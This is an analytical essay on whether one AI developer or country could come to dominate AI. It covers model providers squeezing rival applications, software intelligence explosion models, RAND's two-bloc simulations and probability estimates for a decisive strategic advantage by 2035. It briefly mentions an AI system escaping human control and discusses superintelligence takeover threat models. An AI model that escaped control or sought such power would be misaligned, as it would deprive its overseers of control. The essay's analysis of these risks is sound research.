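Some suppliers can do more damage by refusing to sell than by raising prices. Akimitsu uses the standard result that when the price of an input rises by a small percentage, the cost of the product rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price, or 900%, would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But without gallium, the chip maker couldn't make the chip. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

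### When a model provider would squeeze its rivals

A company that sells access to its AI model may also sell an application that competes with its customers' products. Anthropic does this with Claude Code, a coding agent whose competitors include tools that run on Claude. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when such a company would give rival applications worse service than its own, for example through slower responses or fewer features.

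In the model, the quality of an application depends partly on the service it gets from the AI provider and partly on its own developer's work:

quality = α × service + (1 − α) × effort

The provider can gain customers by improving the service to its own application or by worsening the service to a rival's. The gain from a small change of both kinds is:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s)

Here m is the provider's profit per customer, S is its application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The cost is that some rivals stop buying access:

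p × ρ × η / q

Here p is the fee each rival pays, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the model, and q is the quality of service it gets now. The last term, η, is how sensitive that probability is to quality. If η is 1, a 1% fall in quality makes a rival 1% less likely to use the model. The provider squeezes its rivals only if it gains more than it loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, the profit per customer is $20, the provider's application has 40% of the market, and each rival has 10%. Rivals pay a $4 fee per potential customer, and both ρ and q are 0.9.

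Gain: 0.5 × $20 × 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.1) = $2.80

Loss if η is 1: $4 × 0.9 × 1 / 0.9 = $4.00

Loss if η is 0.5: $4 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = $2.00

The provider treats its rivals fairly in the first case and squeezes them in the second, where they have built their products around its model and can't easily leave. A higher fee also protects rivals, because the provider loses more when one leaves. Price cuts, which are already common in AI, could therefore make foreclosure more tempting. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But the competition that drives prices down also gives rivals other providers to switch to, which raises η.

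Besanson applies the model to four companies and rates the risk as highest at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's risk is low in consumer products and higher in coding. Microsoft reduced its ability to steer customers towards one AI model when it began offering several in March 2026. Besanson acknowledges that these ratings rest partly on judgement. Besanson's model also includes only one AI provider, while the real market has at least three large ones.

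That simplification probably makes foreclosure look easier than it is. Many businesses can already send the same request to different companies' models, so they can leave a provider that treats them badly, as Standard Oil left the Pennsylvania Railroad. They can also use open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw a model that a developer has already downloaded. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" giant, with Meta in mind, that gave its models away to weaken its competitors. The high usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that Chinese developers now play much of that role.

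These escapes work less well when a provider keeps its best model from rivals altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but gave only selected partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson argues that this kind of advantage lasts longer than one from giving rivals slower service, because competition among ordinary models doesn't remove it. A company may have good safety reasons to restrict a model that is unusually good at hacking, but the restriction still gives its partners an advantage, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether safety or that advantage mattered more to the company.

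## Whether AI can make a lead grow by itself

A developer that keeps its best model to itself can also use it to help build the next one. Earlier general-purpose technologies gave their makers much less help of this kind. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers used computers to design better computers, but people still had to think of the improvements. If AI can do that too, the company with the best AI also has the best AI researchers. A small lead could then become a large one, even if customers can switch freely and no patents protect the lead.

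AI can make a lead grow by itself only if the leader gains more from its own AI researchers than its rivals gain from theirs and from copying. Faster progress alone isn't enough, because rivals could speed up as well.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers while the stock of computer chips stays the same. They look only at software, meaning everything about an AI system except the hardware, because sceptics often say that building chips would keep progress slow. If software progress alone kept getting faster, the result would be what they call a software intelligence explosion.

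AI software already improves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The cost of running an equally good model has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson use a halving time of six months for both.

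Full automation would add a huge workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands in early 2025. Eth and Davidson expected many millions within a few years. The number grows with the computing power used in training. The most efficient way to use 100 times as much is to make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so with 100 times as much available, the company can run ten times as many copies.

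The first automated researchers could be slow. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But better software would soon reduce the computing power each copy needs, and Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency would then double every month or two.

The easy discoveries come first, though, so each improvement takes more work than the last. To show how these two effects work against each other, Eth and Davidson imagine a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

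| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, steep case | Months | Papers needed, gentle case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the steep case, each doubling takes three times as much work as the last while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down. In the gentle case, each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, so the doublings get quicker. Taken literally, this calculation implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. A real company would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far above the level of human researchers those limits are.

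Eth and Davidson sum up the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before:

r = 0.7: 2^1.43 / 2 = 1.35

r = 1: 2^1 / 2 = 1

r = 3: 2^0.33 / 2 = 0.63

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If the first doubling took a month, the next three would take about 19, 12 and 8 days with an r of 3. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

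### How good the evidence for acceleration is

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of r, which compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model is trained, so Eth and Davidson raise their own best guess to between 1 and 4.

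All the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from the extra experiments that more computing power allowed. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case the argument is about.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. A second obstacle is that training a new model can take months. More efficient training would shorten the wait, but a company that uses an efficiency gain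 to shorten training can't also use it to build a better model.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up from the group that published the first paper, puts the chance at about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That figure is a judgement based on estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1. A commenter on *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would rather see research on what stops AI from doing the real tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job. This seems fair, since r doesn't matter until AI can do those tasks.

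### What a few months are worth

Suppose that, in the gentle case, a second developer starts the same process two months after the first. The leader is twice as far along when the follower begins. Counting completed doublings, it is four times as far along 4.6 months after its own start, eight times after 6.1 months and sixteen times after 6.9 months. The follower is always two months behind, but the gap in capability keeps growing. If software doubled every two months without speeding up, the leader would stay twice as far along.

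Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had made a similar point about military power in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would transform the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough at the faster pace.

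Kokotajlo thought a developer could hold such a lead because copying wouldn't speed up as much as research. People would still staff the companies and governments, so leaks and spying would happen at roughly their current pace. Developers could also fund themselves with investors' money for years without selling their best ideas. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual.

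He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that his "original argument was wrong." If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If both start working ten times faster, the same 100 secrets put the rival only about five weeks behind. Each week of lead is then worth ten times as much progress, which only makes up for the lead being a tenth as long.

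Kokotajlo compares a leader and its rival to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. When most new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader can avoid this if its stock of secrets grows as fast as everyone's research does. Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be enough for a decisive advantage, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. But he now thinks such a lead would be much harder to keep than he had thought.

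Automated research could help a leader keep its discoveries from rivals. The company would depend less on employees who could leave to found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, and it could do more of its research without publishing anything. But it would also have to keep the results out of its products, or rivals could copy them through distillation.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research institute RAND, asks when one bloc's early lead in AI would grow into lasting economic dominance. The model follows a leading bloc and a following bloc and measures three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. If hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows, once the initial head start has faded:

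change in technology gap = s × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + f × deployment gap

Here b measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and c measures how much better AI increases use. The parameter f is always negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too. The self-improvement parameter, s, is negative if copying shrinks the technology gap and positive if AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy. For example, an s of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years.

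If both s and f are negative, the gaps widen when:

b × c > s × f

Suppose that s and f are both −0.2, so s × f is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the leader pulls away even though its AI doesn't improve itself. If s is positive instead, s × f is negative, and the gaps always widen.

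When hardware is scarce, a bloc can use only as much AI as its chips can run. The leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from using it. With s negative and hardware gaps that tend to close, this happens if:

b × m > s × (h + m)

Here m is how strongly an income gap adds to the hardware gap, and h is how quickly the hardware gap closes by itself. If b is 0.9, m is 0.1, and s and h are both −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the scarcity of chips protects the leader. In a newsletter post about the report, Sytsma uses this to reinterpret DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that seemed to match the best American ones in January 2025, as narrowing the gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or hardware.

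Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for these letters, varying how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity. The table shows how often the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

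| Head start | Runs with a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs with a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The two blocs converged in only 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the head start. In the runs that neither converged nor reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, the gap was still widening. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving AI. Of the other 82, the leader pulled away through hardware in 80 and through learning from use in two.

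### Why the shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for s. The simulations drew s evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of runs on average (0.50/0.80), and the gap had to widen in all of those runs.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive s. About 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the rest. More than half of the runs without self-improving AI converged. The simulations show that self-improvement matters a great deal in this model, but they can't show how likely self-improvement is.

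Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from Eth and Davidson's work. Software that doubles every six months grows at a continuous rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might quadruple that rate, which would add 4.2. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can:

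4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53

The report gives evidence for the half but none for the quarter, and the dispute about copying depends on the quarter. If the leader kept only 5% of the speed-up, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and self-improvement would appear in a quarter of the runs instead of five-eighths. Even if 78% of those runs still reached a hundredfold gap, the overall share would fall from about half to less than a quarter. The true share would probably be lower, because weaker self-improvement takes longer to open such a gap.

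The model also favours the leader by assuming that AI can replace human workers completely, that no third country allies with the follower, and that copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, a gap that grows forever in the model could level off at a large but finite size.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for example by restricting chips. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

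| Type of run | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-improving AI | Containment | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| No self-improvement | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No self-improvement | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, but its effect faded quickly as the income gap grew. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this for self-improving AI, but less clearly without self-improvement, where strong denial at a fivefold gap still worked in most runs and weak denial at the same point usually failed. The percentages without self-improvement are also rough, since they come from only about 80 runs.

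A follower would have more time if AI didn't improve itself. Without self-improving AI, the leader typically took about fourteen and a half years to reach a hundredfold gap. With it, the leader typically took about ten years, and sometimes as few as three.

A real follower has more trouble denying inputs to the leader than the follower in the model does. The United States leads in AI, and it and its allies control the most advanced chips, so export controls currently work against China, the follower. China's limits on gallium exports are closer to the policy Sytsma tested, but they affect only one input.

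### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also pull ahead without restricting anyone, as Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and if two countries both grow by 2% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. But if AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more workers by building chips and robots, and those workers produce more output. Growth could then get faster as an economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much.

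He illustrates the effect with this equation, in which Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose world output starts at 100, with one bloc producing 60 and the other 40, and k is 1/600. After nine years the first bloc produces 600 and the second 100, so the first bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86%.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. The US and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the US alone to about 70%. He seems to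 mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of a country's output to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter can't grow eightfold.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines it might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might not even need to cut off trade, because it could use the threat to negotiate better terms.

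He finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy technology that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. Competing American AI companies would want to sell abroad, and the foreign buyers would have the factories and workers needed to use AI. A German manufacturer could use American AI to design better robots and then build them in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that would make the US richer, including sales to its democratic allies.

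Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that a coalition of the US and its allies extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The coalition's members might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a single company is less likely to be able to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

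Davidson's and Sytsma's arguments both depend on how much a leader can keep secret from its rivals. Davidson treats secrecy as a policy that a government would have to choose and enforce. Sytsma's simulations draw the level of secrecy at random, so they don't show how much effort a high level would take.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

Eth and Davidson reported in early 2025 that several AI researchers thought a coding assistant had roughly doubled their programming speed. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates of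 speed-ups based only on what programmers report.

Research also speeds up less than programming does. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8. Eth and Davidson note that researchers can move to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI handled 95% of tasks, people could put twenty times as much effort into the other 5%. That would help with designing experiments, but extra effort can't make a training run finish sooner.

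Even a large speed-up in research from AI wouldn't show that a lead was growing by itself, because the leading developers all use AI this way and several sell their tools to one another's staff and the public. A better test is whether the same developer stays in front.

### Who has been in front

OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023, but the top position has changed hands repeatedly since then. The table uses Epoch AI's capability index for the first three dates and Artificial Analysis's ranking for the last.

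| Date | Leading model or developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | About 158 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, with OpenAI second | Ranked first |

That is three changes in fifteen months, and the two sources may have missed shorter ones. If s had been as high as 0.5 between these companies, a technology gap left to itself would have grown by about 65% a year, and Google or Anthropic would have found it very hard to overtake OpenAI. The record fits a negative s much better, at least among the largest American developers. One reason is probably that investors have paid for computing power at companies that were behind, whereas the follower in Sytsma's model has only its own income.

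It is less clear whether the leaders have pulled away from developers further back. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leaders rose by only about a month between 2025 and early 2026, and small changes in method could account for that. But if progress sped up over the same period, even a constant lag in months would mean a growing gap in capability, as in the example of the two developers. A compounding lead should also have left Chinese models further and further behind American ones, but in spring 2026 their lag was still close to its average since 2023.

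None of this rules out a change once AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Eth and Davidson's feedback loop fully starts only then, and people still set much of the direction of AI research in 2026. Public rankings could miss the start of the loop because a developer's best model may not be generally available, as with Claude Mythos Preview. A company could therefore pull ahead privately for several months while appearing only to keep up.

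## From the historical record to a forecast for AI

A forecast about who will "win AI" can turn out right or wrong only if it names a measure and a date. Three questions for 2035 do that:

- In 2035, will one developer receive at least 70% of the world's revenue from frontier models?
- In 2035, will the developers of one country together receive at least 70% of it?
- By the end of 2035, will one actor have gained a decisive strategic advantage?

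Model revenue here includes subscriptions, access fees and sales of products that developers build around their own models, such as coding agents, but not computer rental. Google's figure would have to be an estimate. In the third question, an actor is a country, a company or another group of people, but not an AI system that has escaped human control.

The historical count applies directly to the single-developer question because it used the same kind of market share. It is less useful for predicting whether one country will dominate AI. One country dominated six of the ten world markets, but that country was always Britain or the United States, and governments now try much harder to keep AI technology from rivals. The count provides almost no evidence about a decisive strategic advantage, because a company can dominate a market and still be subject to the law. Google, for example, has about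 90% of web search and must still obey court orders.

### One developer with 70% of the revenue

The best single estimate for national markets was 33%. AI developers sell across borders, though, so the world market is a better comparison. Bell ran only about 40% of the world's telephones, so only computing had a worldwide winner. If the four computing markets count as one case, there was one winner in seven cases, which gives (1 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 22%.

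This starting point barely changes if the question is about one year instead of ten. ChatGPT will be thirteen years old in 2035, and all five past national winners were at or near 70% about thirteen years after their markets opened.

The 22% already includes the average effect of each cause of concentration, so it should be adjusted only for the ways AI differs from the earlier markets. A convenient method is to convert the probability to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiply the odds by the factors in the table. The 22% is 2 in 9, which gives odds of 2 to 7, or 0.286. The factors are illustrative, since no dataset could supply them.

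| Cause | How AI differs from earlier markets | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Training costs are very high, but several developers can pay them | 1.2 |
| Network effects | Users gain little from one another | 0.5 |
| Switching costs | Low for models, rising for agents | 1 |
| Patents and governments | No controlling patent, and governments want several suppliers | 0.8 |
| Imitation | Rivals catch up within months | 0.7 |
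| Control of other layers | A few companies own chips, cloud services and popular apps | 1.2 |
| Self-improving AI | Nothing similar in the record | 1.5 |

0.286 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.173

0.173 / 1.173 = 15%

Capital gets only a small upward factor because the need for it excludes small companies more than large ones. Pejic thinks money often translates directly into better models, which would favour whoever can raise the most. But Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta, which funds its AI from its advertising business, released its first frontier model in October 2026. If Meta can meet the capital requirements, there is room for several companies.

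The largest reduction in the estimate is for network effects, because they helped most of the past winners. One reason not to reduce it further is that Google won in search almost without them.

Even if switching costs eventually become high, they may not produce a single winner. Besanson notes that a business can depend on one provider even when many exist, for example if it has built a product around one model's features. If some businesses depend on Anthropic and others on Google, high switching costs preserve that split. They would help create a single winner only if one developer were already far ahead when growth slowed.

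For now, market shares change quickly. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. OpenAI's share of the pair's revenue was therefore at the 70% threshold. Seven months later, at the end of July, Anthropic was at $65 billion and OpenAI a little over $40 billion, so Anthropic had about 60%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives later figures of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, although OpenAI had put its figure at about $50 billion in October.

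Fast imitation has a less obvious effect on revenue shares. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold down prices without winning many customers. Because these models earn their developers little, they may shrink total revenue without shrinking the leader's share. The factor for imitation is therefore 0.7 rather than lower.

The factor for governments is close to 1 because they buy only part of what developers sell. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that the US government deliberately keeps several AI suppliers because it would have no leverage over a sole supplier. That policy could keep a second or third developer in business, but it wouldn't stop private customers from choosing the same developer.

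The estimate is most sensitive to the factors for network effects and self-improving AI. Without the adjustment for self-improvement, it is 10%. Raising that factor from 1.5 to 3 gives 26%, as does assuming that AI has network effects as strong as those in past markets. Starting from a base rate of 33% instead of 22% gives 23%. The factors also aren't independent, because a developer whose AI improved itself would probably be harder to copy. A reasonable estimate is about 15%, with a range of 10% to 25%.

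### One country with 70% of the revenue

The historical rate for a country dominating a world market was 58%. Counting computing as a single case leaves three cases of dominance out of seven (steam engines, cars and computing) and lowers the rate to 44%.

The current position is probably a better guide. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if Google and every other American developer had earned nothing from models, foreign developers would have needed more than $11.5 billion in that quarter to bring the American share below 70%. Chinese developers release more models than American developers do, according to the counts in Akimitsu, but they give many of them away.

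China could push the American share below 70% by 2035 if its developers earned 30% of the world's model revenue. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so its developers would have to win many customers abroad or sell far more AI at home, relative to the size of the economy, than American developers sell elsewhere. Other countries could take some of the revenue too. *Dream machine* (2026) lists France, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Japan as early candidates to fund national models. The United States would also fall short if its leading developers moved abroad or if prices fell so far that model revenue meant little. There seems to be about a 60% chance that one country, almost certainly the United States, will pass the threshold.

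That could happen with the same lag of seven or eight months that separated Chinese and American models in early 2026, so it would not show that American models were far better.

Expert opinion about capability is split. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey with 362 responses from April to June 2026. Respondents placed a slider between two predictions for 2035, that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI or that dozens would. Of the respondents, 46% leaned towards concentration, though not necessarily as far as two or three actors, and 54% leaned towards diffusion. Only 10% placed the slider near the middle. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. The sample was mostly North American and mostly made up of foreign policy specialists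 rather than people who build AI.

### A decisive strategic advantage as a chain of events

With no past cases to count, the best available method is to break the event into steps and estimate each one:

- A: AI progress becomes self-reinforcing by 2035.
- B: if so, the leader's advantage outlasts its rivals' attempts to copy it.
- C: if so, rivals and governments fail to stop the leader in time.
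- D: if this chain breaks anywhere, some other route leads to a decisive advantage by 2035.

probability = A × B × C + (1 − A × B × C) × D

All the inputs below are illustrations.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: self-reinforcing progress | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| B: lead outlasts imitation | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| C: nobody stops the leader | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| D: another route | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
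| **Decisive advantage by 2035** | **1%** | **7%** | **36%** |

Several forecasters expect the automation that A requires to come soon. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" has moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. These forecasts may be too aggressive, but recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems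 would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Automated coding isn't enough for A, since each improvement in AI must also make the next one come faster. Forethought's 60% chance of a large speed-up applies only once AI can do all of the research. A middle value of 60% for A therefore depends on full automation being very likely by 2035 and on a somewhat weaker speed-up also counting as A.

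People disagree most about B. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI has mostly automated AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow". That would put B close to 100% and raise the middle case from 7% to 20%. The record so far suggests a much lower figure, because the lead has changed hands among American developers and open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. But people still did most of the research during those years.

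C covers both foreign rivals and the leader's own government. Rivals might threaten to attack or sabotage the leader's data centres, but they would have to notice the danger and act in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, points out that the first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme came two years after a defector exposed it. A delay like that could be longer than the whole race. The leader's own government may be quicker, but if it took over the company instead of restraining it, the government would hold the advantage itself. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in this way.

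The routes in D don't require self-reinforcement. The essay mentions autonomous weapons, defences against nuclear missiles and AI that is extremely good at persuading people, all of which could come from steady progress. A country that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might also pull far ahead. But in RAND's simulations, a leader without self-improving AI typically needed more than fourteen years to reach a hundredfold advantage in income. That is too slow to happen by 2035, so D has a small probability.

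Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which matters most.

| Input changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| A: self-reinforcing progress | 5% | 10% |
| B: lead outlasts imitation | 4% | 13% |
| C: nobody stops the leader | 6% | 13% |
| D: another route | 6% | 10% |

B affects the forecast most because its high value is six times its low value, compared with three times for A and C. D varies tenfold, but even its high value is only 5%. Better evidence on how quickly rivals can copy automated research would therefore narrow the forecast more than another estimate of when automation will arrive.

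The middle case probably understates the risk, because A, B and C are likely to be high together. Very fast progress would leave less time to copy the leader or to stop it. Giving the middle case half the weight and the other two a quarter each raises the estimate to about 13%. An estimate of around 10% is defensible, but so is one several times higher or lower.

### Published forecasts

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios but gives no probabilities. The scenarios are based on two uncertainties: how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one.

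| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of entry | Where most of the profit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Companies with special data or industry ties |
| Big AI | No | High | Leading developers |

A single developer is likely to get 70% of the revenue only in the Big AI scenario, and even there Gahntz expects an oligopoly. If Big AI had a 40% chance, and one developer reached that share in a third of those cases, the overall chance would be 13%, close to the estimate from the historical record. Gahntz also finds that chip and computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios, so concentration in those layers doesn't depend on who wins the model market.

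Grogan predicts more definitely that AI will end up looking more like the electricity grid than a monopoly search engine. He expects several suppliers to sell nearly identical models at low prices, with most of the value going to the businesses that use them. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million, though that figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Anthropic's annualised revenue has also grown faster than his argument would suggest, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, by his figure, to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Customers may be paying for products such as Claude Code more than for the model underneath, which would fit his view that value moves towards applications.

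The electricity comparison is also weaker than it looks, because most households had only one possible supplier. AI has no wires to duplicate, so its market could well turn out differently, but its resemblance to electricity is not a reason to expect that.

*Dream machine* predicts that the model market of 2031 will resemble the cloud market of 2024, with several major families of models. The author is less confident in this prediction than in the book's other five. Three companies have about 63% of cloud sales, so this is also a forecast of oligopoly.

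Narayanan and Kapur studied six capital-intensive industries: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. In most of them, competition or regulation left the companies that built the infrastructure with thin profits. They expect the same for AI models and consider a monopoly unlikely. They estimate that recovering $4–8 trillion of investment in five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year at a net profit margin of 5%.

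But if prices fall to the cost of running a model, nobody recovers the cost of training one, and some developers will probably leave. The survivors could then raise prices. This process can take a very long time, judging by Narayanan and Kapur's own example of aviation, where airlines have earned poor returns for eight decades without one of them taking the market. In chip manufacturing, by contrast, TSMC came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to escape low prices by building products that are hard for customers to leave, which makes several locked-in groups of customers more likely than one.

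### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these forecasts conflict over facts. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that self-improving AI will suddenly put one or more developers far ahead, a scenario called a "hard takeoff". Setting A to 5% in the middle case lowers the chance of a decisive advantage from 7% to about 2%. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, by contrast, gives superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031.

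The essay's other numbers come from two judgements. It puts the chance that the leading project will try to dominate the world at two-thirds, and the chance that it will aim for a shared outcome at one-third. It estimates that an attempt at domination has a one-quarter chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future, and that aiming for a shared outcome has a three-quarters chance.

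Unipolar: 2/3 × 1/4 = 17%

Multipolar: 1/3 × 3/4 = 25%

Catastrophe: 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 58%

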